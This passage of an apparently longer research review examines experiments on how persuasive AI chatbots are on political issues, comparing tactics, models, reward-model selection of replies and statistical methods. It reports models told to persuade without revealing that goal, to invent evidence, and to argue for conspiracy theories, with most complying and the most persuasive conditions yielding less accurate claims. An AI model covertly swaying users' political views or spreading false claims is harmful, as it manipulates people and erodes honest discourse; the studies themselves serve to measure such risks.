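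Blumenau and Lauderdale also found that when a type of argument worked well for one side of an issue, it tended to work well for the other side too. This suggests that some tactics suit some issues better than others. If so, researchers who write 100 messages about a single policy will learn which tactic works for that policy, but not which works in general.

People's judgements of what is persuasive can be a poor guide to what changes their minds, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,600 new participants. For each policy, some people read the strongest arguments in favour and the weakest against, and others read the reverse. Estimated support was higher in the first group on all 12 policies, with the largest gap on a sugar tax (19 percentage points, interval 13 to 24). The gaps were also larger where larger ones were predicted from the first experiment, so the judgements were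 informative about persuasion. This experiment compared the best arguments with the worst, whatever their type, so it didn't test whether one tactic beats another.

Professional advertisements vary too. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns used the technology company Swayable to test 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Participants watched an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Researchers can use the complete archive, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results.

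| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mainly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The advertisements' effects are smaller than those of the AI messages, as one would expect when the outcome is a vote instead of an opinion on a policy. But the variation relative to the average effect is similar, with a standard deviation of about 51% of the average for the advertisements and 59% for the AI messages.

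Coders rated the advertisements on features that academics and campaign professionals consider important, such as negative tone, emotion, facts about the candidate and the person delivering the message. Features associated with larger effects in one set of elections often weren't in another. Part of that inconsistency may be chance, but even together, the main features explained at most about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice. Campaigns also hadn't assigned these features at random, so negative advertisements may have differed from the rest in other ways.

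If nobody can reliably predict which messages will work, a persuader can gain a lot by testing them. Suppose a campaign asks an AI for 10 messages on one issue, shows each to 100 people and keeps the one with the best result. If messages vary by 3.42 points, the chosen message will on average be about 4.2 points more persuasive than a typical one. Its measured advantage will be about 6.5 points, because choosing the best result also favors messages that got lucky in the test. The true gain is still several times the 1-point advantage that one good tactic might have over another, and the campaign can get it with only 1,000 participants, without learning which tactic works best.

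## Eight tactics and many models compared in conversation

The British conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, were large and varied enough to compare tactics, whereas a campaign that tests ten messages and keeps the best one doesn't learn which tactic to use next time. The experiments covered 707 policy positions, and every conversation produced a new text.

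| | Dates | Participants | AI models | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 13 | Model size |
| Study 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | 5 | Training for persuasion |
| Study 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 4 | Strong commercial models |

In study 1, most people had two conversations, the first about one of 10 issues with any of the 13 models and the other about one of 697 further issues with GPT-4o. In studies 2 and 3, each person had one conversation, about one of the 697 issues. Control participants chatted about harmless topics such as cats, dogs or working from home.

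About 79,400 of the 91,823 persuasive conversations used one of eight tactics, chosen at random. The model was also chosen at random, except in the second conversations of study 1, so most of these conversations could help compare both tactics and models.

### Responses and people

The participant numbers in the table add up to 76,977, but this total counts people once for each study they joined. The participants used 42,357 different Prolific accounts. The University of Oxford, in *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), announced "nearly 77,000 UK participants", which most readers would take to mean nearly 77,000 different people.

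The difference matters because two responses from one person tell researchers less than responses from two people. Someone who is stubborn about housing is probably stubborn about taxes too. If each person gives m responses on average, and responses from the same person correlate at ρ, the responses are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number of responses = number of responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

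Here m is 76,977 / 42,357, or 1.82. If ρ were 0.3, the 76,977 responses would give about as much information on the average effect as 61,800 responses from different people. Less information is lost when researchers compare tactics, because the computer picked a tactic anew for each conversation, which spread stubborn people evenly across the tactics.

About 73% of the participants in studies 2 and 3 had already taken part in an earlier study, assuming nobody joined the same study twice. At the end of that earlier study, they had read that the AI was designed to argue persuasively, which could have made them more resistant. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points in the three studies, so this experience doesn't seem to have made much difference. The comparison is a little rough because the study 1 figure comes from the conversations about the 10 issues.

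### Who dropped out

Few participants dropped out after assignment to a group, but the dropout rate varied by model. Of those assigned to the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, 10.6% never gave a final opinion, compared with 3.1% of the control group. They may have quit because the model wrote nonsense. Dropout did not differ significantly between the tactics in any study.

When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, the advantage of the best tactic fell from 2.29 to 2.20 points and the effect of the smallest model from 1.24 to 1.13. This assumption would overstate the effects if people dropped out because the AI had annoyed them and turned them against its position. But only about 3% of people assigned to the best tactic dropped out, so those people would have had to move more than 70 points away from the AI's position, on average, to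 cancel the tactic's advantage.

### Which tactics worked best

For each conversation, the researchers gave the AI a prompt, or written instructions, to win support for a position without revealing that goal. The basic prompt added only that the AI should be as persuasive as it could. The other seven prompts each described a tactic.

| Prompt | What the AI had to do | Advantage over the basic prompt, in points | 95% interval |
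|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with strong evidence, offer facts the person is unlikely to know, cite studies | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other six tactics and switch between them | 1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections, like a professional advocate | 1.26 | 0.81 to 1.71 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially in the person's community, hold the view | 0.04 | −0.41 to 0.49 |
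| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals and invite the person to share their own | −0.02 | −0.47 to 0.43 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and present the position as serving them | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, listen and reflect the answers back before arguing | −1.53 | −1.96 to −1.10 |

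Compared with no persuasive conversation, the information prompt shifted opinions by 10.60 points, and the basic prompt, which only told the AI to be persuasive, shifted them by 8.34. The information prompt was therefore 27% more persuasive, but a campaign using the basic prompt would still get almost four fifths of the information prompt's effect.

Each tactic had about 10,000 conversations. After adjustment for earlier opinions, the standard deviation of people's answers was about 16 points, so the standard error of a difference between two tactics was about 0.23 points. This gave the experiments 80% power to detect a difference of 0.64 points. The information prompt beat the mega prompt by 0.92 points, or about four standard errors, so its lead is very unlikely to be chance. The mega and debate prompts were too close to rank, and so were norms, storytelling and the basic prompt.

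Under the mega prompt, the AI could have matched the best tactic by using only information. In study 3, however, it made an average of 12 factual claims per conversation under that prompt, compared with 22 under the information prompt. These models evidently weren't good at identifying the most persuasive tactic on their own.

The information prompt did best in three of the four sets of conversations, beating the basic prompt by 2.65, 2.05 and 2.81 points. In the conversations about the 10 issues, the debate prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.97 points and the information prompt beat it by 1.41, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two. The results for deep canvassing varied far more than chance would predict. The deep canvassing prompt trailed the basic prompt by about 0.7 points in study 2 but by 3.5 points in study 3, where the models were stronger.

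Deep canvassing may have done poorly because the AI had at most ten turns and spent the early ones asking questions, which left less time to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may see an AI as less empathic than a human canvasser. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since people in study 3 wrote about 6.7 messages in these conversations, compared with 5.4 under the information prompt. The researchers stress that their results apply to these tactics as AI models carry them out, and don't show that the tactics are weaker in general.

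The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for the presence of each tactic, to check that the models had followed their instructions. The tactic in the prompt got the highest average score in every case. But nobody compared these grades with human ones, and a model may be poor at judging whether another model's story is moving or merely recognisable as a story.

A bigger problem is that each tactic had only one prompt, so the intervals in the table don't reflect how much the results depend on the prompt's wording. The storytelling prompt, for example, told the AI to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online. A prompt that let it use a documented case might have worked better or worse.

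### Model size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations its developers used to train it on text. To isolate the effect of size, they trained ten open-weight models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest shifted opinions by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. In this group, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13).

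Among models trained for conversation by their own developers, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval is wide because there were only ten estimates and because developers train their models differently, which can hide the effect of size. The researchers also had to use outside estimates of compute for the commercial models, whose developers keep it secret. More conversations would have made each model's result more precise, but the researchers mainly needed more models.

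Later training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Study 3 compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which researchers think had the same training compute. About 5,300 people talked to each. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09), slightly more than the 3.19 points the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI had changed how it trained the newer version, but the experiment can't show which change made it more persuasive.

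In study 2, the researchers tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model, which scores another model's output.

1. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from study 1 to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be, given its beginning.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading AI wrote 12 possible replies (20 in study 3).
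3. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

Using a reward model to choose between candidate replies added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) to the persuasiveness of two open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points and became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, the method added only 0.63 points on average (0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think the method could work better with candidates that use different tactics, since all the candidates in their experiment followed the same prompt.

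The other method was imitation, in which the researchers trained the Llama models on 9,270 dialogues after which people had changed their minds more than expected. This added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69). Unlike a null result from a small pilot, this one is informative, because it rules out a gain of more than about 0.7 points for the method as tested. However, the comparison slightly favours the original models, because they used the eight prompts, which beat the basic prompt by 0.3 points on average, while the imitating models had no tactic prompt.

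Imitation may have failed because the opinion changes in the selected dialogues depended more on the listeners than on the AI. The researchers chose the quarter of dialogues with the largest unexplained changes in opinion. These changes had a standard deviation of 16 points across all dialogues, so people in the top quarter moved about 20 points more than expected. If the true persuasiveness of conversations varies with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as it did for the American written messages, then only about 5% of the variance comes from the conversations, and the selected ones would be about 1 point more persuasive than average. The rest of the 20 points would reflect people who were easy to persuade or who answered differently by chance. The reward model was trained on the same kind of noisy data, but it used unsuccessful conversations as well as successful ones, which would have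 helped it identify what made a conversation persuasive.

### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

The prompts that produced more factual claims were mostly more persuasive. The researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in every conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated at 0.77 with the final opinion, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

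The correlation has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so it could be very weak or almost perfect. The interval is this wide, despite tens of thousands of conversations, because the correlation is calculated across only eight prompts. More conversations would make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but a precise correlation would need more prompts.

The number of conversations matters little here. By a standard approximation, even if the researchers had measured all eight prompts perfectly and found a correlation of 0.77, the confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.96. With 50 prompts, it would run from about 0.63 to 0.86. Researchers would therefore learn more about whether facts explain a tactic's success by writing 42 more prompts than by recruiting another 70,000 people.

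The interval for the estimate of 0.30 points per claim is much narrower, but probably too narrow, because the analysis seems to treat each prompt in each set of conversations as separate evidence, although the same eight prompts appear four times. The norms prompt is also an exception to the pattern. In study 3, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation with the norms prompt and 4 with the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, the norms prompt should have done about 2.3 points better than the basic prompt, but it did 0.9 points worse. A statistic about how many neighbours support a policy may persuade people less than a fact about what the policy does.

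Random assignment shows that the information prompt is more persuasive, but not that the facts are the reason. The prompt also included instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case. Researchers could isolate the effect of the facts by varying their number while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

The claims also became less accurate under the more persuasive conditions. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, this share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. Using the reward model lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts.

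The AI's persuasiveness does not appear to come from false claims. In study 2, the researchers told one Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−1.74 to 0.28). But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it made many more false claims.

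### Whether the information prompt helps some models more

The information prompt's advantage over the other seven prompts was 1.84 points for the older version of GPT-4o and 1.71 points larger for the newer one. The interval for this difference between versions runs from −0.04 to 3.47, even with more than 10,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the difference as significant in their methods but report p = 0.056 in their results. They would have needed about 2.2 times as many conversations for 80% power to detect a true difference of 1.71 points.

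The evidence is clearer for GPT-4.5, whose gain in study 3 was 3.15 points larger than the older GPT-4o's (1.35 to 4.94). The study 2 estimate was similar, at 2.53 points, but wasn't significant because that study had about a quarter as many conversations with the two models. For Grok-3, a model from xAI, the extra gain was 0.95 points (−1.41 to 3.31), so it may have gained more than the older GPT-4o, less, or about the same.

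The standard error of the GPT-4o interaction was 0.90 points, about four times that of the overall comparison between two tactics. The experiments could thus show that the information prompt beats the basic prompt, but for most models they could only roughly estimate how much the model changes that advantage.

### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a persuader who combined the best model, training and tactic would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

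Basing such an estimate on the combination with the best result would exaggerate the effect. Study 3 had 128 combinations of model, tactic, reward model and personalisation, with an average of about 140 conversations each, so each combination's result has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If all 128 were equally persuasive, chance alone would make the best one look about 3.5 points better than the average. The same problem inflates the measured advantage of a campaign's best message.

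The researchers avoided it by cross-fitting, a method that keeps the data used for choosing separate from the data used for measuring.

1. They split the conversations into parts and set one part aside.
2. On the remaining parts, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted the change in opinion from the study, model, training, tactic and personalisation.
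3. They used it to predict the results in the part they had set aside, then repeated the process until every conversation had a prediction.
4. They took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and compared the opinions people actually gave afterwards with those of the control group.

The forest that scored each conversation had not been trained on it, so a person's unusually large change of mind could not raise their own conversation's score. If a combination did well only by chance, its measured effect would usually fall towards its true value in the data set aside.

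The 15.9-point estimate still comes from only 500 conversations. With a spread of 16 points, its confidence interval would extend roughly 1.5 points to either side. Comparing it with the 9.4-point average also overstates what a competent campaign would gain from the combination, because that average includes weak models and poor tactics. In study 3, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 points and the newer GPT-4o reached 15.4, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data. Anyone who gave a strong commercial model the right instructions could therefore get most of the maximum effect.

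The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 factual claims each, compared with 5.6 across all conversations. The fact-checking model rated 30% of these claims inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

### Who was persuaded, and of what

The Prolific participants were not a representative sample of UK adults, but weighting their responses to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the results for model size. Weighting can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that differences between tactics should generalize to other people better than absolute effects do, because results from online workers and representative samples were strongly correlated in earlier survey experiments. That is plausible for the comparison between facts and stories, but those experiments didn't involve conversations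 with an AI.

Participants also reported their opinions straight after the conversation, when some may have wanted to be obliging. A person who has heard 20 facts may feel more pressure to concede something than one who has heard two, in which case politeness would explain part of the information prompt's lead. The researchers questioned some participants again a month later but did not observe votes, donations or other behaviour.

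Most participants stayed much longer than the two turns required to receive their fee, but they had signed up for a study and had nothing else to do in that browser window. AISI notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that it's unclear how many people would choose to have them outside a survey. A tactic with a 2.29-point advantage among people who finish the conversation could lose it if the tactic makes more people close the chat.

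## Whether the ranking of tactics holds across models and studies

The prompt that told the AI to lead with facts did best in Britain, but the ranking of tactics may change with the models tested. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same information prompt and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The prompt made two of OpenAI's models less persuasive.

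### Seven models and a campaign video

The researchers recruited 19,145 Americans through Prolific for two experiments. In the first, run in August 2025 with 12,988 participants, the chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In the second, run in November 2025 with 6,157 participants, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on one of the same two issues.

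Participants gave their opinions on a five-point scale. For the main results, the researchers calculated the share who ended up on the chatbot's side, treating neutral answers as not on its side. The table shows how many percentage points each persuader added to that share compared with the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

| Persuader | Immigration, first experiment | Minimum wage, first experiment | Both issues, second experiment |
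|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) | 18.7 (5.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) | 14.7 (4.2) |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) | 15.6 (2.9) |
| Grok 4 in both | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) | 11.8 (3.0) |
| Campaign video | 13.5 (1.3) | 5.9 (0.8) | |

Claude's lead over Grok is fairly certain. Averaged over the two issues, it was 3.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) in the first experiment and 6.7 (standard error 1.5) in the second. The standard errors in the last column are large mostly because persuasion varied between issues and sides. That variation affected every model, so much of it cancels when two models argue the same case. The order of GPT and Gemini is less certain, and they swapped places between the experiments.

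The AI models were more persuasive than the campaign video, but only the immigration comparison randomly assigned people to watch a video. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers moved those participants into the control group and used the video's effect from their 2025 study, which was 9.7 percentage points (standard error 1.6). When they reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, the effect fell to 5.9 and its standard error halved, which is odd because reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. The AI average of 13.6 is still 3.9 percentage points higher than the original 9.7, and the standard error of that difference is 1.7.

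Chen and colleagues found no such advantage in the 2025 study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted an index of immigration opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the three-minute video of a teacher shifted it by 0.349 (p = 0.60). A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements had a larger effect, by 1.5 points out of 100 (standard error 0.6), though the share of people persuaded was almost the same.

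Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to the newer models' greater capabilities, but they also changed the prompts. The 2025 chatbots followed guidelines based on training materials for canvassers, which told them to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. In the second 2025 experiment, the chatbots typically wrote about 280 words per conversation, compared with about 610 in the first 2026 experiment. A canvassing prompt did worst of the eight tested in Britain, so some of the improvement may come from dropping that approach.

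### How strong the evidence for an interaction is

Half of the chatbots in each experiment received the information prompt and half the plain one. In the first experiment, the information prompt changed the share of people persuaded by −0.2 percentage points on average, with an interval from −2.1 to 1.7. In the British study, the information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt. A gain of that size would be about 4.6 percentage points here, which the experiment was large enough to detect.

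That average conceals a drop for GPT-4.1, from 17.1 percentage points with the plain prompt to 12.7 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 18.5 to 19.2. To find out whether the prompt affects the two models differently, researchers have to compare the two changes:

standard error of the difference between the changes = √(1.2² + 1.1² + 1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

| Quantity | Estimate, in percentage points | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
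|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with plain prompt, against control | 17.1 | 1.2 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 with information prompt, against control | 12.7 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Change for GPT-4.1 | −4.4 | 1.6 | −2.7 |
| Change for Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Difference between the two changes | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The evidence that GPT-4.1 persuades people is very strong, since both of its effects are more than ten standard errors from zero. The evidence that the information prompt makes it less persuasive is weaker but decent. The evidence that the prompt affects GPT-4.1 and Claude differently is weaker still, with p = 0.03 and an interval from about 0.5 to 9.7 percentage points.

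Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because four models form six pairs and this one was chosen after the results were known. With a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, the difference would have to be at least 2.64 standard errors from zero to be significant. The calculation does make the standard error slightly too large, because all the groups share a control group, whose error cancels when one effect is subtracted from another. Correcting for this raises the difference to about 2.4 standard errors, still short of the threshold. A single test of whether the prompt had the same effect on all four models avoids choosing a pair and gives p = 0.03, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference.

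The five-point answers provide better evidence than a count of who ended up on the chatbot's side, because that count omits any shift that didn't move someone onto or off that side, such as a move from strong to mild opposition. Converted to a 100-point scale, the answers show that the information prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect by 2.4 points and raised Claude's by 2.2. These changes differ by 4.6 points with a standard error of 1.5, or 3.1 standard errors, which passes the corrected threshold.

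### The pattern in the second experiment

The second experiment is a better test because the first had already suggested what to look for. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt to 11.0 with the information prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. Those changes differ by 12.3 points, more than twice the difference in the first experiment.

It is better to calculate the difference separately for each of the four combinations of issue and side, then average the results, weighting them by precision. This gives 11.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2. The published standard errors of the four overall averages include the variation between issues and sides, so plugging them into the formula gives a standard error of 9.0, which would make the difference look like noise.

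The true standard error is probably larger, because the published standard errors for single prompts are barely larger than those for whole models, which had twice as many participants. Raising the single-prompt standard errors by 40% to allow for the smaller samples gives the difference a standard error of 3.2. The difference is still 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the second experiment clearly repeats the pattern.

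The interaction is also large enough to change the ranking of models. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The stable ranking that Chen, Kalla and Le describe, with Claude at the top, is an average over the two prompts. Someone who wanted to use or restrict the most persuasive model would need to know which instructions it would receive.

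The size of the interaction for other issues is much less certain. GPT-5 lost 2.6 percentage points when it argued against lower college fees for immigrants and 22 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage. If the four combinations are a sample of all the cases a chatbot might argue, the average interaction has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even with the smaller published errors.

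### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the change from the plain prompt to the information prompt on both outcomes. The figures for the second experiment come from the published averages.

| Models | Share persuaded, first experiment | Share persuaded, second experiment | Points out of 100, first experiment | Points out of 100, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | −4.4 | −9.4 | −2.4 | −5.9 |
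| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 1.8 | −2.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

Much of the disagreement with the British experiments comes from the GPT models. Without them, the information prompt improved results on the 100-point scale by an average of 2.0 points in the first experiment (three models, interval 0.8 to 3.2) and about 3 points in the second. In the British experiments, its advantage over the basic prompt was about 2.3 points. Excluding results that don't fit can make studies appear to agree, so this comparison would deserve little trust if the GPT models had done badly only once, but they did badly in both experiments and on both outcomes.

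The information prompt may still suit other OpenAI models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4.5 more than the older GPT-4o, so knowing which company made a model helps little in predicting how that company's next model will respond to a tactic.

The difference in outcome measures explains some of the remaining disagreement. For Gemini 3, the information prompt reduced the share of people persuaded but increased the average shift in opinion, though both changes are small and the reversal could be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share persuaded did not improve with the prompt, but the average effect rose by a sixth.

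Two issues are also a weak basis for a general conclusion. If a tactic's advantage has a standard deviation of 2 points across issues, its average has a standard error of 1.4 points over two issues, even with unlimited participants, and less than 0.1 points over 707. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect by 6 to 9 percentage points on the minimum wage and lowered it by 1 or 2 points on immigration. This contrast may reflect such variation, though chance could also explain it.

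The time limit may also have mattered. The survey automatically moved people on after 500 seconds, while British conversations averaged nine minutes. GPT-5 typically wrote 1,096 words and the other models between 560 and 770, so GPT-5's participants had the most to read in the same time.

To look for other explanations, Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5 mini compare small batches of conversations and suggest what made some more persuasive. This produced a list of ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations for each one on a scale from 1 to 5. With the information prompt, GPT-5 asked fewer questions about the participant (the average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8), suggested fewer actions to take outside the chat (1.8 to 1.2) and hedged more (3.1 to 3.6). Suggesting actions was the strategy most strongly associated with persuasion, with each step in its rating corresponding to 0.38 steps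 on the opinion scale. Named sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, at 0.007 steps (interval −0.013 to 0.026).

The ratings don't explain why the information prompt hurt GPT-5. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a state representative once the person has been persuaded, so persuasion may have caused the suggestion. GPT-5 also became less argumentative with the information prompt, which should have helped, because argumentative conversations were the least persuasive. The researchers treat these associations as exploratory. For GPT-4.1, another technical fault stopped the survey from saving the transcripts, so nobody can check them for an explanation.

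### Facts in three national elections

Differences between countries could also explain the disagreement, but other evidence makes this less likely. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues had AI models talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the conversations persuaded people in all three countries, and that the AI lost more than half of its persuasive power when the researchers stopped it from using facts and evidence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

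This result seems to contradict that of Chen, Kalla and Le, but Lin and colleagues took facts away from an AI that would normally use them, while Chen, Kalla and Le told an AI to use more. Both results could be right if the first few facts produce most of the persuasive effect. Chen, Kalla and Le also point out that banning facts may make a model worse at arguing in general, in which case the drop in persuasion would be larger than the facts' own contribution.

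A third study gives some indirect evidence that content matters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought the AI was a human expert. The effect therefore didn't depend on people deferring to a machine, though the arguments contained more than facts.

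A few dozen test conversations are enough to show that a model won't attempt a persuasion task, but researchers need thousands of participants to show that a prompt makes one model a little less persuasive than another. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Most complied and increased participants' belief in the theory, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

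### What pooled studies measure

A meta-analysis is more precise than any single study in it, but it mixes different models, tactics and issues. The random-effects method that separated real differences between messages from chance can do the same for differences between studies. The standard deviation of the studies' true effects is τ, and τ² is the between-study variance. Larger studies reduce chance error but don't change τ, so only more studies, or a better understanding of why they differ, can compensate for a large τ.

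In an extreme example, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled two experiments with 3,208 people in total. Among people who saw no warning about AI, opinions moved 8.42 points towards the AI's side, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34. An interval that wide suggests the shifts in the two experiments differed by roughly 8 points. The pooled estimate of the warnings' effect was much more precise, a 48% reduction in persuasion with an interval from 37% to 60%. This may be because the researchers measured the effect as a percentage, which can stay similar across studies even when the amount of persuasion doesn't.

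A confidence interval for the pooled mean shows how uncertain the average is. Someone about to use a tactic in a new setting needs a prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in that setting is likely to be:

95% prediction interval ≈ mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + standard error of the mean²)

In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the four combinations of issue and side was 7.1, 16.2, 20.1 and 31.4 percentage points. The mean is 18.7, with a confidence interval from 8.7 to 28.6, and τ is about 10. The prediction interval runs from −3 to 41 percentage points, but this is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in τ, which is hard to estimate from four results. The usual correction widens the interval to between −30 and 67, which makes it almost useless for predicting a fifth case.

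### An average of no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were, on average, about equally persuasive. An earlier preprint, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, used eight studies and also found no significant difference.

An average difference near zero can mean that AI and humans are equally persuasive everywhere, or that AI is more persuasive in some settings and less persuasive in others. Suppose the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation of true differences across settings (τ) is 0.15 in standardised units. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, AI would be more than 2.5 points ahead in a quarter of settings and more than 2.5 points behind in another quarter. More studies would narrow the confidence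 interval around zero but would not reduce these differences.

The results in the review varied a lot. Tadepalli attributes most of the variation to which model was used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic. Those explanations are plausible, but 12 estimates are very few for testing all three at once. With several models and topics to distinguish, a statistical model can fit much of the variation by chance. The studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, so the average mostly describes models that companies have since replaced.

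*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people and found that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Tadepalli puts the advantage at about 5 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. Whether AI beats humans therefore depends partly on the conditions of the comparison, which an average over differently designed studies leaves out.

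### When small studies give different answers

Reviews also have to account for missing studies. If researchers publish mainly significant results, small studies appear in the literature only when their estimates are large. Egger's test is a common check for whether the size of the estimates is related to their standard errors. In the review by Hölbling and colleagues, this relationship was significant (p = 0.018).

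The researchers also used trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical studies to fill gaps in the pattern of published estimates. It added none, and they concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. That conclusion is too reassuring, because both methods are weak with only 12 estimates and they gave different results. Egger's test can also suggest bias when the cause is a real difference between studies, for example if small studies use conversations and large ones use single messages.

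Selective publication may exaggerate how much studies comparing AI with humans disagree, while leaving their average close to the truth. A large advantage for either side makes an interesting paper, but a small study that finds no difference may go unpublished.

Pooling makes more sense when researchers ask nearly the same question in each trial. The AI Trials Observatory, which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released in November 2026, is a living review of trials on AI and the accuracy of people's beliefs, to which they add new trials as they appear. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of conversations with AI. Someone planning a tenth trial also needs to know how much the true effects vary between trials, as measured by their standard deviation, τ. Ignoring the uncertainty in the mean, a τ of 0.05 would put the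 tenth trial's true effect between about 0.35 and 0.55, which is precise enough to choose a sample size. With a τ of 0.20, the effect could range from 0.06 to 0.84, and the number of participants needed for 80% power would range from about 20 to more than 4,000 per arm.

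## Behaviour, lasting change and ordinary use

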